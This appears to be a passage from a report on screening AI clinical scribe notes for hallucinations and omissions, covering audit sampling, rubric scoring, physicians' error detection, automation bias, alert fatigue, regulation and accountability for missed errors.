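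*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) shows how much an estimated error rate can depend on items that nobody checks. Physicians judged a sample of the 286 flagged items in a test set of 1,047, and the researchers had to assume an error rate for the other 761. They assumed zero for the benchmark's original labels, which gave an overall error rate between 13.1% and 27.1%. Every percentage point added to that assumption would raise both ends of the range by about 0.7 points. The researchers chose zero to favour the labels they were criticising, but a hospital that assumes its own detector misses no errors will overstate the detector's performance.

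The sample must also be random, because no formula can correct for doctors who skip the hardest notes. Some notes can still have a higher chance of selection than others. Merad and colleagues describe sampling more heavily where the machine's uncertainty is highest, then adjusting for each item's known chance of selection.

Measuring misses precisely takes a lot of clinicians' time. In the screening example, the detector passes 8,650 notes, of which 100 (1.2%) are flawed. To estimate that percentage to within half a percentage point, clinicians would have to read about 1,460 of the passed notes. This would take 243 hours, longer than reading all the flagged notes, and would still only narrow the number of missed notes to between 57 and 143. A hospital can spread this work out by auditing a few notes every week, as long as neither the detector nor the scribe changes much.

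If a hospital raises an alarm whenever a weekly test is significant at the 5% level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the tests are independent. Merad and colleagues' software includes a confidence sequence, a method that keeps the total risk of a false alarm within a set limit however often staff check the results.

### Monitoring at Salford Royal

Salford Royal Hospital in England is an example of how machine scoring can extend a clinical audit. Between 2017 and 2021, clinicians there graded an average of 47 discharge summaries a month, spending 8 minutes 35 seconds on each. Hudson, James and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, trained a Llama 4 model on 1,876 of these summaries. The model judged whether three sections were "perfect": actions for the family doctor, medication changes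 and advice for patients.

The model then scored 107,000 summaries from the same period in about 14 minutes. At the clinicians' pace, this would have taken 15,300 hours. The clinicians' monthly figures dipped at the end of 2019, but the dip disappeared when the model scored 1,000 summaries a month. With 47 summaries, the margin of error for the first section is about 13 percentage points, so dips of that kind are to be expected.

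The project measured how well people had written their summaries, so it is evidence about monitoring quality and doesn't show that the model could find fabricated statements. Hudson and colleagues tested the model on past summaries, not as a live system. The model was weakest on medication changes, with an AUC of 0.67, where a mistake could be especially dangerous.

Hudson and colleagues recommend periodic manual audits in case writing habits change and the model becomes less accurate. Prediction-powered inference could use the labels from these audits. If clinicians labelled 47 new summaries a month and the model scored another 953, the margin of error would fall from 13 percentage points to about 7, based on the model's published accuracy on the first section.

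Such monitoring seems to be rare for AI scribes. Yesil (2026), in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors*, summarizes a review of 52 studies of these products, which found that formal accuracy checks were uncommon and harm monitoring was almost absent. One exception is the pilot at UC Davis Health described earlier, where physicians also graded each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if uncorrected (*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*).

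### Rubrics that clinicians write once

The rubrics that Shah and colleagues collected for 823 cases are lists of weighted criteria, each beginning "Reward for". A model decides how fully a note meets each criterion, from 0 to 1, and calculates

score = 100 × Σ(weight × fulfilment) / Σ(weight).

For example, a rubric might give 5 points for recording a new penicillin allergy, 3 for the change in blood pressure treatment and 2 for the follow-up date. A note that records the allergy, mentions the treatment but not the new dose, and omits the date might earn 5 + 1.5 + 0 = 6.5 out of 10 points, or 65%.

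To check that a rubric captured its author's judgement, the clinician picked the best and worst of several machine-written notes on the case, and the model then scored both notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score. Clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, and about half passed. The researchers used 1,646 of them, two per case. Clinicians worked 919 hours in total, which is 67 minutes, or about $112, for each of the 823 cases, so the final test set cost more than the $29.50 per accepted rubric suggests.

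The rubrics were sensitive enough to show progress over seven versions of the company's scribe. The median score rose from 84% to about 94%, mostly when the developers switched to newer language models. By then, at least a quarter of notes scored 100%, so the same rubrics could hardly measure further improvement.

Shah and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3 write a rubric for every case, at about 2 cents per rubric. They used Kendall's τ to compare how different rubrics ranked the same ten notes.

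| Versions of the scribe | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and o3's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

The machine's rubrics caught up partly because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other. When nearly all notes score well, rankings depend on small differences. The researchers acknowledge this but point out that agreement with o3's rubrics didn't fall in the same way. They recommend using machine-written rubrics for routine tests and clinicians' rubrics to check them. Canvas Medical, which makes the scribe, funded the work.

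Rubrics are better at catching omissions than fabrications, because a clinician can list the facts that a good note must contain but not everything a model might invent. Every criterion awards points, so an invented allergy doesn't lower the score unless a criterion covers it. A developer who relied on rubrics would still need a detector for unsupported statements.

### How many errors do reviewing clinicians catch?

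The screening calculation assumed that a clinician who reviews a flawed note always finds the error. Biro and colleagues tested this assumption in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians, who each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and each one was missed by at least 13 of the 20. Only one physician addressed all four errors, yet 90% of the group called the drafts trustworthy.

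This was a small simulation of short messages, and the physicians may have been less careful than they would be with real patients. But more than a fifth of the drafts were flawed, and if errors are rarer in practice, readers may be less alert to them.

The case for screening is stronger when clinicians miss many errors. If they catch a third of the errors in the notes they read, reading all 10,000 notes finds 167 of the 500 flawed ones. Reading only the 1,350 flagged notes finds 133, in less than a seventh of the time. If highlighting the suspect passage raised the catch rate above 42%, reading the flagged notes would find more errors than reading all 10,000 without highlighting.

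### Do flags help?

Bedi and colleagues tested their flags in 75 reviews by three clinicians, all of them co-authors. The clinicians highlighted 60.3% of omissions with the flags and 50.4% without them, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). If every omission the system flagged is also counted, whether or not the clinician responded, the figure with flags rises to 79.0%. Reviews took no longer with the flags.

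In this small test, flags drew attention to problems but did not clearly lead to better summaries. Editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without flags, as measured by GPT-5's labels. Clinicians corrected 51% of the hallucinated sentences that the system had flagged and 58% of those it hadn't. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch and so relied on the flags less.

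Flags can also make readers too trusting. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms of automation bias: following wrong advice, and failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. The second is the bigger danger in screening, since a reader may assume that an unflagged passage is correct.

Most experiments concern the first. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and visual explanations did not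 reliably prevent the harm. In these diagnostic tasks the AI gave an answer, so the effect on someone checking a note could be smaller. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify, and an unflagged claim in a long record is very hard to verify.

A rough calculation shows when this would matter. Suppose a clinician catches a third of errors unaided and 90% of those the detector flags.

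| Detector's recall | Errors caught if the clinician still reads the rest as before | Errors caught if the clinician reads only the flagged passages |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | 72% |
| 25% | 48% | 23% |

Over-reliance on the better detector does little harm, but a clinician who trusts the weaker detector's flags catches fewer errors than one who has no detector. On these assumptions, the two clinicians would catch the same number of errors if the detector's recall were 37%, which is about the recall of Fox and colleagues' single prompt for omissions.

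### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings after seeing too many false ones. There is little direct evidence on whether hallucination detectors cause it. Bedi and colleagues did not record whether clinicians accepted or rejected each flag, and they leave the study of false alarms, trust and over-reliance to a future trial in a health system.

The likely burden on doctors depends on whether the system flags whole notes or individual sentences. Under the assumptions in the first example, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would see about three flagged notes, two of them false alarms. Bedi and colleagues' system flagged an average of 2.3 sentences in each summary of a hospital stay, so 20 summaries would have 46 flags, more than half of them wrong. A busy doctor might dismiss that many flags without checking them.

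AI-drafted messages already show how unwanted output can add to the workload. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 healthcare professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts their system produced. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. Researchers at Dartmouth studied 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how errors in drafts can take up the time the drafts were supposed to save.

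### What regulators require

Under the NHS guidance described earlier, a hospital in England can use flags to direct a clinician's attention, but staff must still check every output, including unflagged notes.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it mentions automation bias by name. Organizations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act applies in stages, and whether a scribe counts as high-risk depends largely on whether it is a medical device that needs outside assessment.

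US rules are more scattered. Federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. California requires a disclaimer on AI-generated messages about a patient's health unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them. None of these rules sets a minimum review time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

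The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, also runs a regulatory sandbox to work out with developers how to assess AI medical devices. In one test there, a language-model judge assessed machine-written radiology conclusions. Fox and colleagues report that the judge classified omissions as a lack of support in the source, while radiologists considered them a separate kind of error. A regulator given a single score from such a judge could not tell whether the conclusions contained unsupported claims or left out findings.

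### Who answers for the missed errors?

Screening is useful because hospitals won't carefully review every note. The 225 hours in the first example average 1.35 minutes per note produced, and a hospital could plausibly find that time. Spending ten minutes on every note would take more than twice the 4.5 minutes that clinicians spent editing drafts in the simulations cited earlier. A detector can also send only difficult cases to an expert, as CHECK does when its database and classifier disagree.

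The argument against this approach is that clinicians remain responsible for errors the system does not show them. Junior doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* expected to be individually responsible for reviewing and approving everything the AI wrote. According to recent work cited in *From model failure to system harm*, a clinician's presence is not enough unless they have the knowledge, mental space and authority to intervene. Bitterman, a researcher quoted in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, calls human review essential but warns that it "isn't a single solution".

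Both arguments are sound. Screening can find more errors per hour than unaided reading, but it is still unfair to blame the reader for the errors that remain. Whoever sets the threshold decides roughly how many flawed notes will pass without a flag, and an audit can estimate that number in advance. In the first example it is 100 in every 10,000. The clinician who signs one of those notes usually has no say in the threshold, so the hospital and the vendor should answer for the misses they chose to accept. The hospital should also schedule paid time for reading the flags.
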